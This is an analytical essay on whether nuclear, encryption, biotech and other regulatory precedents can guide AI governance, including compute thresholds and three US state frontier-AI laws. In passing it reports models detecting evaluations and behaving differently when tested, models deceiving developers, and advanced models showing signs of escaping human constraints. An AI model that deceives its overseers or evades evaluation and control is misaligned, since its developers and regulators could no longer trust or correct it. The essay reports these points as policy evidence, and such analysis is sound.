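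Kahn and Horowitz add that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important application of nuclear technology in world politics is a weapon, while AI is useful in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon. This is a strong objection to an agency that would oversee AI in general, but a weaker one to the proposal from OpenAI's leaders, which covered only the few largest projects.

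Kahn and Horowitz's remaining objection is that AI becomes more valuable to a state gradually, as its performance improves, whereas even one old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI development therefore has no obvious point at which an agency should step in. They accept that superintelligence might change this by giving whoever builds it a lasting lead, but they call the concept "ambiguous and unproven".

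Röhrlich's history weakens the contrast between nuclear technology and AI. She finds that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where to draw the line between peaceful and dangerous activity. Governments had to negotiate that line, and they often chose rules that states would accept over rules that would have been hardest to cheat. AI negotiators who cannot find a natural line would face a more familiar problem than the critics suggest.

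Both pairs of critics propose other models, such as the way the US Food and Drug Administration approves medicines in stages. These proposals are also arguments from precedent and need the same scrutiny.

### Three attempts at nuclear control

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, named after Bernard Baruch, who presented it to the United Nations for the United States. Under the plan, an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear fission and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States, which alone had the bomb, would have given it up only once the controls were working. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

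A treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons took much longer. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts that Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, expected eight more states to have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Both superpowers feared this and tacitly worked together to prevent it. Negotiations began in earnest in Geneva in 1965 and produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968. States with nuclear weapons promised to disarm eventually, and the others promised not to acquire them.

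Only four of the eight countries on the list ever built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. The treaty probably helped, but so did American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan.

People who argue from this history suggest four operative reasons for nuclear control: the weapons could cause a catastrophe, they required a scarce material that inspectors could trace, governments agreed on the danger after Hiroshima, and the superpowers became vulnerable to each other. The jurists' test of co-presence and co-absence is whether a feature appears and disappears with the outcome.

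| | Baruch Plan (1946) | IAEA (1957) | NPT (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm was possible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons required scarce, traceable material | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Governments knew what had happened at Hiroshima | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each superpower could devastate the other | No | Partly | Yes |
| What the superpowers had to give up | National control of their own programmes | Very little | Little at once |
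| Result | Failed | Founded | In force from 1970 |

The factors in the top three rows are the same for all three attempts, so they cannot explain why one failed and two succeeded, though they may still be necessary. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the difference to the fourth row. They argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

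The explanation in the fifth row fits the results at least as well. Both successful agreements let the superpowers keep their weapons, while the one that failed would have taken them away. Three cases are too few to separate this explanation from mutual vulnerability, and Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on several other factors, including excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

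The IAEA's inspections mainly check that countries that have renounced nuclear weapons keep their word. The companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States, with Chinese companies behind them. An "IAEA for AI" with the power to inspect their laboratories and halt their projects would therefore bind the leading powers themselves. That is closer to the plan Baruch proposed in 1946, which failed, than to the successful institution the proposal is named after. The jurists required a ruling to carry over to the new case unchanged, and the IAEA's inspection model doesn't.

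Proposals modelled on the NPT avoid this difficulty. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have a group of countries regulate their own most advanced AI, share the benefits widely and deny essential inputs to countries that stay out. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with rules about its use. The nuclear precedent supports these plans better because the leading states would keep their lead. Other countries may find the plans unfair for the same reason, a complaint also made about the NPT.

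### Danger and agreement about danger

Afina and Lewis wrote in 2023 that "at the moment" nobody had hard evidence of catastrophic risk from AI. By late 2026 governments were issuing warnings. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee about a letter from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. According to the letter, companies are using AI to build their next models, and there is evidence that this speeds up their work. The institute said it is "highly uncertain" how far the process will go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without people.

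That is evidence for one way in which people might lose control of AI, but not for how likely it is. AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima. If the nuclear precedent depends on such a disaster, it would support an agreement only after the disaster that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Several important figures of the early nuclear age believed that they couldn't stop it. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create, and its founders were as uncertain about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers now are about the future of AI. Critics who contrast nuclear consensus with disagreement about AI overstate how much agreement there was in the early nuclear age.

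The two countries furthest ahead in AI would have to agree, and there are now signs of a common fear. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In the same month Qiushi, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" The essay warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an explosive growth in AI's intelligence could threaten human survival.

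A British prime minister and an essay in a Chinese party journal expressed the same worry within weeks of each other, but neither statement commits anyone to inspections. Britain is not one of the two leading AI powers, and the essay is not a negotiating position. Governments can easily endorse the principle that humans should stay in control while believing that their own companies already respect it.

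Even full agreement about the dangers of AI might not be enough to secure a treaty. In 1946 the Americans and the Soviets both knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, and the Baruch Plan still failed. Agreement would make it easier to start negotiations, but the nuclear case gives little reason to expect it to settle who must accept limits.

### Compute and uranium

Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials have distinctive signatures, and routine inspections can detect even tiny traces. The closest equivalent in AI is compute, the processing power of specialised chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, Eoin McNamara (2024) suggests that governments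 could track the chips that developers use for training, much as they track weapons-grade uranium.

Sastry and colleagues developed this idea at length, and Hatz reports that they concede two limits. Chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. And once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it, which has no direct nuclear parallel. The Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium after its spies stole American bomb secrets, whereas someone who steals a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

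A further difference concerns training compute. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he attributes this to better algorithms and considers training compute an inadequate guide to what a model can do.

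Anthropic treated 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that since June the company has recommended a threshold ten times lower, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Robert McNamara expected nuclear weapons to become two to five times cheaper, but a bomb still needs a minimum amount of fissile material to sustain the chain reaction. If there is a similar minimum for the compute behind a given AI capability, developers do not seem to have reached it. Inspectors who look only for large training runs would therefore have to keep lowering their size threshold as the compute required falls, and each time they would have more companies and chips to watch.

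In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He supposed that the first of Anthropic's recent top models, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods have made training about three times more efficient. A developer could then match that model with about 10²⁶ operations, which is still a great deal. But two more threefold gains would reduce the requirement to about 10²⁵, the lower threshold that Anthropic now recommends. Nesov's inputs are an outsider's guesses, so the calculation shows only how quickly a fixed threshold could go out of date.

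Inspectors can also judge the danger of uranium by measuring its enrichment, since weapons generally need uranium enriched to about 90 percent, but they lack such a measure for AI. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, could play a similar role. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits for it and not pass one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

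Kaplan welcomed the idea but doubted that loss would be enough on its own. Three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149, though companies calculate loss on different data, and the index scores come from different test set-ups. These models gained much of their ability from later training, as if uranium could become more explosive without further enrichment.

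Evidence from China points the other way. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences before Chinese companies can use large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. Another developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027.

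Anonymous sources made this prediction a week after the rule took effect. It is still hard to see why companies would expect such delays if compute had stopped mattering. The same article also contains evidence for the critics. Z.AI's delay is partly due to American companies' success in blocking distillation, training a model on a stronger one's answers. Z.AI has also released a smaller model that it says matches rivals three or four times its size because of a better design.

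Reuters, in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), reported that distillation could undercut the chip controls because it lets Chinese developers draw on capabilities that American companies paid to create. A cartel that controlled only chips would therefore leak capabilities. Restricting access to its best models' outputs as well would reduce the leakage, but this goes well beyond tracking a physical input.

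Anthropic's figures and Moonshot's fears are compatible. Anthropic disclosed what it took to train individual models. A company also needs compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms, for models that fail and for serving customers. Moonshot's sources were talking about losing access to a large part of the company's compute supply. McCandlish himself says compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

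The comparison with uranium therefore supports the modest conclusion that controlling chips can slow a developer down, perhaps by six months or more for each major model. Kahn and Horowitz similarly said that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up. Controlling uranium can do more, because a state that has none cannot build even a bad bomb. A treaty on AI would also require inspectors to be able to find a secret project, and evidence that chip controls delay a rival does little to show whether they could.

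### Mutual vulnerability

During the Cold War each superpower knew that a nuclear attack would bring a devastating reply, a situation called mutual assured destruction. Hatz describes a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues to adapt this logic to superintelligence. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", the expectation that rivals would sabotage its data centres would deter a state from trying to develop superintelligence alone and dominate the others.

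The proposal borrows the form of nuclear deterrence but would work differently. A nuclear attack is obvious to the country that suffers it, but a country that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence project has to notice it in time and decide when it has become dangerous. Since AI improves gradually, the country could easily strike too early or too late. The weakness of the uranium comparison also affects this proposal, because the project will be easier to hide and harder to sabotage if powerful models come to need less compute.

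Boudreaux and colleagues think an agreement like the NPT is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what stability would mean for AI. This is plausible, although the IAEA was founded before the superpowers were fully vulnerable to each other. Their view also leaves out that a country may be vulnerable to its own AI as well as its rival's, if the AI Security Institute and Qiushi are right about the risk of losing control. Eoin McNamara suggests that all the powers share a basic interest in not endangering humanity's future, and that one of them could take a voluntary first step and press the others to follow. Governments will act on that interest only if they believe in the danger, so it matters whether the November warnings become official policy in Beijing and Washington.

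### Inspection between rivals

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent than the IAEA for proposals that the leading AI powers inspect each other. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union both agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and let each other's inspectors watch.

Some of the studies in Hatz's review examine how these checks might work for AI. Mauricio Baker concludes from the history of arms control that such checks could be manageable if governments prepare the technical methods early and focus on things inspectors can verify, such as chips. Alan Hickey draws a more demanding lesson from the INF Treaty, that inspectors must be able to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones. This is harder with AI than with missiles, which can be distinguished by size and range, because the same chips can train a medical model or a weapon's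 guidance software.

In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which uses of compute a company should have to limit. They accept that no definition can perfectly separate work that makes AI more capable from work that doesn't, so they would rather count too much work as capabilities work than too little. Röhrlich says nuclear negotiators also had to draw this sort of line, and such a line would be a reasonable starting point for talks.

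Inspection also exposes secrets. Jeffrey Ding's study of American nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China found that sharing complex safety technology takes close technical work and great trust, because each side risks revealing sensitive information. American and Chinese AI companies guard their methods closely, and relations between their governments are poor.

The INF Treaty has not lasted as well as the NPT. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which also limited the two countries' nuclear weapons. But the INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, which would be a long time for an agreement about AI.

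## Comparing several regulated technologies

The three attempts at nuclear control had too much in common to show why two succeeded. Comparing different technologies might do better. If governments controlled some well and others badly, a feature that the successes share and the failures lack would be a good candidate for the operative reason.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for RAND, a US research organisation, Vermeer (2024) compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose them mainly because influential people had already proposed governing AI like one or another of them. The four are therefore worth checking, but they aren't a representative sample of regulated technologies.

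### Four technologies

Vermeer counts nuclear control as a success, though the risk of nuclear war remains. Only ten states have ever had nuclear weapons, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

The US government funded the research that led to the internet, then largely left it to the researchers, who published and debated their proposals openly. In 1995 the government privatised the main network it had funded. Vermeer thinks this approach may be the best form that governance led by the private sector can take. It also left governments with less power. For example, the body that sets internet standards once refused a US request to change them so that officials could lawfully read communications.

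Regulating encryption went badly. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government needed it. Then academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, tried to stop public funding of such research and warned that a scientific symposium would break arms export rules. After an outcry, the agency began talking to academics in 1979, and they agreed on a limited security review of research papers.

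The agreement didn't last. Over the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, while banks, hospitals and online shops came to depend on it. Determined foreign buyers got strong encryption anyway. The National Research Council published a critical report in 1996, and within a few years the government dropped most of the controls.

Genetic engineering offers examples of both successful and failed restraint. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that they might create microbes that cause cancer. Researchers everywhere respected a voluntary pause on the riskier experiments, and in 1975 about 140 people, including a Soviet delegation, met at Asilomar in California to set conditions for resuming them. In 2018, however, a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited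 babies. He had edited the embryos in breach of Chinese regulations, and other researchers had known but had not stopped him.

Vermeer does not recommend any of these models outright. His advice depends on how AI turns out:

- If AI could do broad harm, takes great resources to build and depends on physical things that inspectors can monitor, something like the nuclear regime may suit it.
- If it poses little risk, governments could fund research and leave most of the governing to private bodies, as they did with the internet.
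- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, trusted scientific bodies could help researchers agree on rules, as they did for genetic engineering. Governments should be wary of repeating the encryption controls.

This is better than a bare comparison because Vermeer explains why each precedent would apply. But each piece of advice rests on only one or two technologies. Vermeer also doesn't settle which situation AI is in, and the answer may change. Training a leading model is still expensive, but if better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed, AI will move from the first situation towards the third.

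### A table of cases

Vermeer lists four features of each technology: whether it is dangerous, has both military and civilian uses, is costly to develop, and involves physical things that governments can control. His histories suggest a fifth, whether the people who had to follow the rules agreed with them.

The US government required seat belts in all new cars from 1968, despite opposition from the car industry (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). As late as 1984, 65 percent of Americans in one poll opposed mandatory seat belt laws. Yet by the official estimate, belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over four decades.

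| Case | Serious danger | Military and civilian uses | Costly to develop | Physical things to control | Agreement on the rules | Did control work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Internet | No | Yes | Less over time | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Vermeer |
| Encryption exports | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Combining DNA, 1970s | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
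| Embryo editing, 2018 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Seat belts | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The entries on agreement and all those in the last two rows are judgements based on these accounts, and someone else might fill in a few of them differently.

A jurist would strike out any feature that is missing from a success or present in a failure. In the first four rows, this rules out danger, because the internet did well without it and the encryption controls failed despite it. It rules out military use for the same kind of reason, and high development cost because the pause on recombinant DNA research worked without it. The two remaining features, physical things to control and agreement on the rules, are present in every success and absent from every failure.

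The last two rows count against both explanations. Embryo editing involved cells and patients, which officials can regulate, but control still failed. Seat belt rules worked without agreement. So none of the five features alone explains the results.

Two combinations of factors fit all six rows. One theory is that control works when there are physical things to control and either the people concerned agree or the technology is costly to develop. The other replaces the cost of development with how easily officials can check what people are doing. Officials can easily see whether someone is wearing a seat belt, for example, but not whether an embryo has been edited. The first theory implies that control over AI will weaken as AI gets cheaper to develop, however well officials can inspect it. The second implies that governments should invest in better inspection.

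The table isn't enough to decide between the two theories, because five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways and the six cases cover at most six of them. Adding ease of checking as a sixth feature raises the number to 64. Both theories also share a weakness with the Hanafi argument about grandfathers, since each gained a new part only after a counterexample turned up.

Encryption offers one better comparison. The review of research papers worked for some years after 1979, even though there was nothing physical to control. Later the agreement collapsed, and so did the controls. Because the technology was the same in both periods, this is fairly good evidence that agreement matters, and it counts against both combined theories. It isn't conclusive, because commercial demand for encryption grew enormously at the same time.

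The entry for the internet is also open to dispute. Bommasani and colleagues use the internet as a warning. Its designers built it for a small community that trusted one another, and in 1988 a student's self-copying program infected 5 to 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. The weaknesses it exposed persisted after the network became commercial. Vermeer and Bommasani and colleagues can both be right, because Vermeer is judging growth and innovation while Bommasani and colleagues are judging security. But if the internet counts as a failure, we can rule out both agreement and physical things before looking at embryos or seat belts.

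Comparing several technologies rules out some arguments. Nuclear technology has both military and civilian uses and is still regulated, so having both uses does not by itself make AI ungovernable. Nor can we assume governments will succeed simply because the danger is great, since they failed to control encryption despite seeing it as a serious threat. Vermeer ends with a remark by the researcher Matthijs Maas that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half". Comparing cases can identify some of the wrong lessons.

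### Aviation, medicines and nuclear power

Proposals for domestic safety rules usually draw on industries that governments already regulate closely. In the part of her review on such rules, Hatz describes researchers who look to civil aviation, medicines, finance and nuclear power. They borrow four main devices:

- *Licensing.* Wasil and colleagues would adopt a principle from nuclear power that the developer must show that risks stay below a set limit. The regulator doesn't have to prove that they exceed it.
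- *Audits.* Stein and colleagues suggest that private firms could check a developer's management and security, while a public body tests the models whose safety matters most.
- *Incident reporting.* Ortega recommends deciding in advance which events developers must report, including near misses.
- *Liability.* Trout looks at nuclear liability laws, which often make a plant's operator responsible for any accident, limit what it must pay and require insurance or a government guarantee.

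In the United States, aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants all need official approval before use, undergo government inspection, and have systems for reporting things that go wrong. These industries are much safer than they would be if anyone could sell an untested drug or fly an uninspected airliner. But the three devices are always present together, so the jurists' test cannot separate them, and it is hard to tell which does the most good.

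Liability is the exception. Makers of aircraft and medicines mostly face ordinary lawsuits, while nuclear operators have special rules. If all three industries are reasonably safe, the special rules can't be necessary for safety. They may still serve another purpose, such as making nuclear power insurable.

The comparison would be more informative if some country had required incident reporting for aircraft without licensing them, or licensed them without requiring incident reporting. Several American states are now doing something like this with AI.

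### Three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

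The table draws on the text of the Illinois law and on summaries of the others. *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers, is the source for the California and New York dates and for New York's deadline and fine.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Approval of models before release | No | No | No |
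| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Private lawsuits for violations | Not expressly barred | Barred | Barred |

None of the three laws copies the licensing used for aircraft or medicines. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee before operating in Illinois, but the state does not judge whether the developer's models are safe. In California, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can seek civil penalties, though employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue.

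The main difference is the audits, which have no equivalent in the California or New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee must not depend on the result.

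An Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements, mainly that it write a safety plan covering certain topics and follow it. A developer could pass with a weak plan if it followed that plan faithfully. This is closer to an audit of a company's accounts than to the approval of an aircraft, where officials also judge the aircraft itself.

Incident reporting for AI also differs from the aviation system it is modeled on. Aviation investigators can learn from near misses before anyone dies, but the Illinois law loses much of this benefit. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. So if someone steals a dangerous model and nobody gets hurt, the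 developer need not report the theft under that definition.

After audits begin in 2028, it will be difficult to tell whether they help by comparing Illinois with the other two states, because a company usually sells the same model in all three. If audits make a model safer, Californians will benefit as well. A better test would compare how the same companies behave before and after 2028, though much else about AI will change in that time.

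### The precedents that drafters used

The nearest precedents for these laws were other AI laws and proposals. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) names three influences: a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act, and the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Newsom commissioned after his veto. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes SB 315 as "modeled after similar laws in California and New York". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds in those laws.

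Three states with nearly the same law have therefore not made three independent judgements that the law is good. Newsom had invited other states to copy California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for them when he signed it.

Some of what Illinois copied from California came from bargaining. To meet opponents' concerns, SB 53's supporters raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Illinois then adopted the $500 million threshold. Illinois also bargained over its own bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified who could act as an auditor after Anthropic, among others, raised concerns.

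Comparisons with older technologies come mainly from Bommasani and colleagues. They present the histories of the internet, tobacco and the oil industry as warnings, and more briefly describe pesticides, building codes and seat belts as successes. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 uses the tobacco case to justify making developers disclose what they know about risks.

Tobacco companies had research confirming that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The US surgeon general linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and from 1966 the law required only a mild warning on packets. The operative reason, on this account, is that companies knew more about the danger than the public did and had an interest in hiding it. AI developers also know more about their models than anyone else. Bommasani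 and colleagues acknowledge that AI may be relevantly different because many AI companies have called for transparency and published safety plans. That makes concealment less likely, but it hardly counts against a duty to disclose, which would be a small burden on an honest company.

The tobacco case gives less support to the idea that disclosure is enough. Good evidence against smoking was public by the 1950s, but the companies spent years casting doubt on it. Bommasani and colleagues draw the same lesson and recommend independent checks, which SB 53 left out. The successes they cite also suggest that disclosure is not enough, because in each the government set a standard. Building codes specify the height of a stair, regulators evaluate the safety of pesticides, and carmakers had to install seat belts. SB 53 sets no such standard and requires developers to explain whether and how they manage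 catastrophic risks.

The choice of cases also favours early action. Bommasani and colleagues looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, and in all three of their warnings the government did too little. Their main cases don't include a government that acted too aggressively, as the United States did over encryption. They admit that pesticides, building codes and seat belts are easier to regulate because they stay within borders, and that people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society.

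### When copied rules do harm

A critic of copying existing regulation could accept that licences made aircraft and medicines safer and still think that they would make AI no safer, or even less safe. Trials can show whether a medicine works, and a drug does not behave differently because someone is studying it, whereas AI models sometimes do. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being evaluated, and say the science of testing them is immature. A licence would then certify a model as safe when nobody had established that it was. The public would trust the licence, and the paperwork would favour companies that could afford it.

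Export controls on encryption show that the harm can be real. Vermeer reports evidence that American software companies lost sales to foreign rivals that faced no such controls. The controls also made people less secure, because standards included deliberately weak encryption so that products could be exported, and those weaknesses remained after the rules ended. They caused a serious web security flaw discovered in 2015, and experts linked them to flaws found in 2023 in a radio system that emergency services use.

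The encryption controls did their damage by limiting how strong a product could be, so they are strong evidence against that kind of rule. None of the three state laws limits what a model can do. A ban on publishing model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, is a closer parallel. Vermeer warns against relying on that sort of control, because software spreads easily and American free-speech law may protect its publication.

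The argument about testing is a good reason not to copy medicine's licences yet. It is a much weaker objection to incident reports and published risk assessments, because these would give regulators evidence they lack. Without specific rules, the matter would also be left to the courts, where remedies can come late. American states and the four largest tobacco companies did not settle until 1998, more than thirty years after the surgeon general's report on smoking. The companies' payments over the next 25 years were estimated at $200 billion or more, but smoking had already killed many people by the time of the settlement.

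False reassurance is a harder problem for the new laws. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he objected that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Kaplan's figures, most of the 2026 Claude models fall below that threshold, so Newsom's original objection was probably right. A model below the threshold is not a "frontier model" under these laws, however capable it is, so its developer need not publish the risk report required for a larger model. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

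## Arguing from past technologies in general

The drafters of the state laws borrowed from particular laws and industries, while other people argue from the history of technology as a whole. They point out that many inventions frightened people at first, that the fears were mostly exaggerated and that societies adapted, and they expect AI to follow the same pattern.

An argument from past technologies in general is an induction about new technologies that its supporters apply to AI, much as reference class forecasting uses finished railways to predict the next one. Supporters do not have to claim that AI resembles any particular invention or find an operative reason, so an opponent gains little by showing that AI differs from electricity. The opponent has to challenge the list of cases or show that AI is an exception nobody had examined, like al-Ghazali's crocodile.

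### Alarms that came to nothing

When little harm follows an alarm, the danger may never have been real, or people may have heeded the alarm and removed the danger. Only the first kind of case supports the induction. Before 2000, for example, programmers warned that computers storing years as two digits would misread the new date. Companies and governments spent enormous sums on repairs, little went wrong, and people still argue over whether the money was wasted.

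| Technology | Did people warn early? | Did anyone act on the warning? | Did serious harm follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining DNA, 1970s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two-digit years, 1990s | Yes | Yes | No |
| Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | Yes | No | No |
| Leaded petrol, 1920s | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Gases that damage the ozone layer, 1930s | No | No | Yes |

Of these alarms, only the one about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was plainly exaggerated. Some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, but physicists ran it without harm. Caution may explain the good results in the first two rows. The doctors who warned about lead in petrol were right, yet drivers in some countries were still burning it eighty years later. Refrigerator makers used the ozone-damaging gases for about forty years before anyone discovered the problem.

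Five cases are too few to show how often alarms are exaggerated. A longer list would contain many more silly fears, but it could be a biased sample, because people remember alarms that make a good story.

The physicists defended the collider by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the moon at higher energies than the collider's for billions of years without destroying either. They did not cite earlier panics. Their argument is about the feared disaster itself, so it would be just as good if every earlier alarm had been justified.

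The claim that societies adapted also leaves out what happened to some of the people in them. In the early nineteenth century, power looms ruined Britain's handloom weavers. Britain adapted and later generations were richer, but many of the weavers never recovered. Someone who recommends leaving AI alone because societies adapt is also judging that losses like theirs are acceptable.

Even a perfect record would leave some risk. Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if something has never happened in *n* trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens next time is 1/(*n* + 2). By this formula, after fifty major inventions without a global catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1/52, or about 2 percent, which would be high if the catastrophe were human extinction. But the formula ignores differences between inventions, so the chance would be the same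 2 percent even if the next one were the zip fastener. Laplace applied the formula to the sunrise, and added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident than the formula suggests.

### What survivors can observe

If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to observe it, so any surviving observer sees a history without human extinction, however dangerous technology is.

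Suppose five technologies so far could have ended humanity. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance of surviving all five was 0.99⁵, or about 95 percent. If each had a 30 percent chance, it was 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. An observer on another planet who saw humanity survive should therefore treat its survival as evidence favoring the lower risk by a factor of between five and six. Some philosophers think people on Earth should not use the evidence this way, because they could not have observed any other outcome.

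That conclusion is disputed. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The man could not have noticed his own death, but he should still suspect that they meant to miss. If Leslie is right, survival is ordinary evidence that the risks were low.

The objection also applies only to extinction. Survivors can observe wars, poisonings and near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis, and use them to estimate how often things go badly wrong. So the objection weakens inductive arguments about human survival but has little effect on those about jobs or misinformation.

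### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known case for expecting AI to follow the usual pattern of past technologies. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species.

Their main argument is about causes. Narayanan's slides on the essay describe four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an editor that helps write code. Individuals start using the products, for example to make simple apps, and people adapt their ways of working to the technology only later. Most of the delay comes from building products and changing habits and organisations, so a sudden improvement in models need not bring a sudden change in society.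 Similarly, factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt the shop floor around them, which took decades.

The argument from slow organisational change differs from the induction about alarms because it identifies an operative reason, which is that organisations change slowly whatever the technology. One can check whether they are doing so with AI. The argument would also still hold if most past alarms turned out to have been justified.

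Slow change gives people time to notice problems, but it doesn't make a technology safe. Smoking, for example, spread over decades and killed millions of people. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where legal scholars discuss recent work, also observes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws about the harms of existing AI, such as deepfakes and lost jobs. The reviewer expects the word "normal" to cause constructive misunderstanding.

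The two have kept to their position. They published a companion guide in September 2025. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), a notice for a January podcast with Kapoor, still presents AI as closer to electricity than to "a runaway superintelligence".

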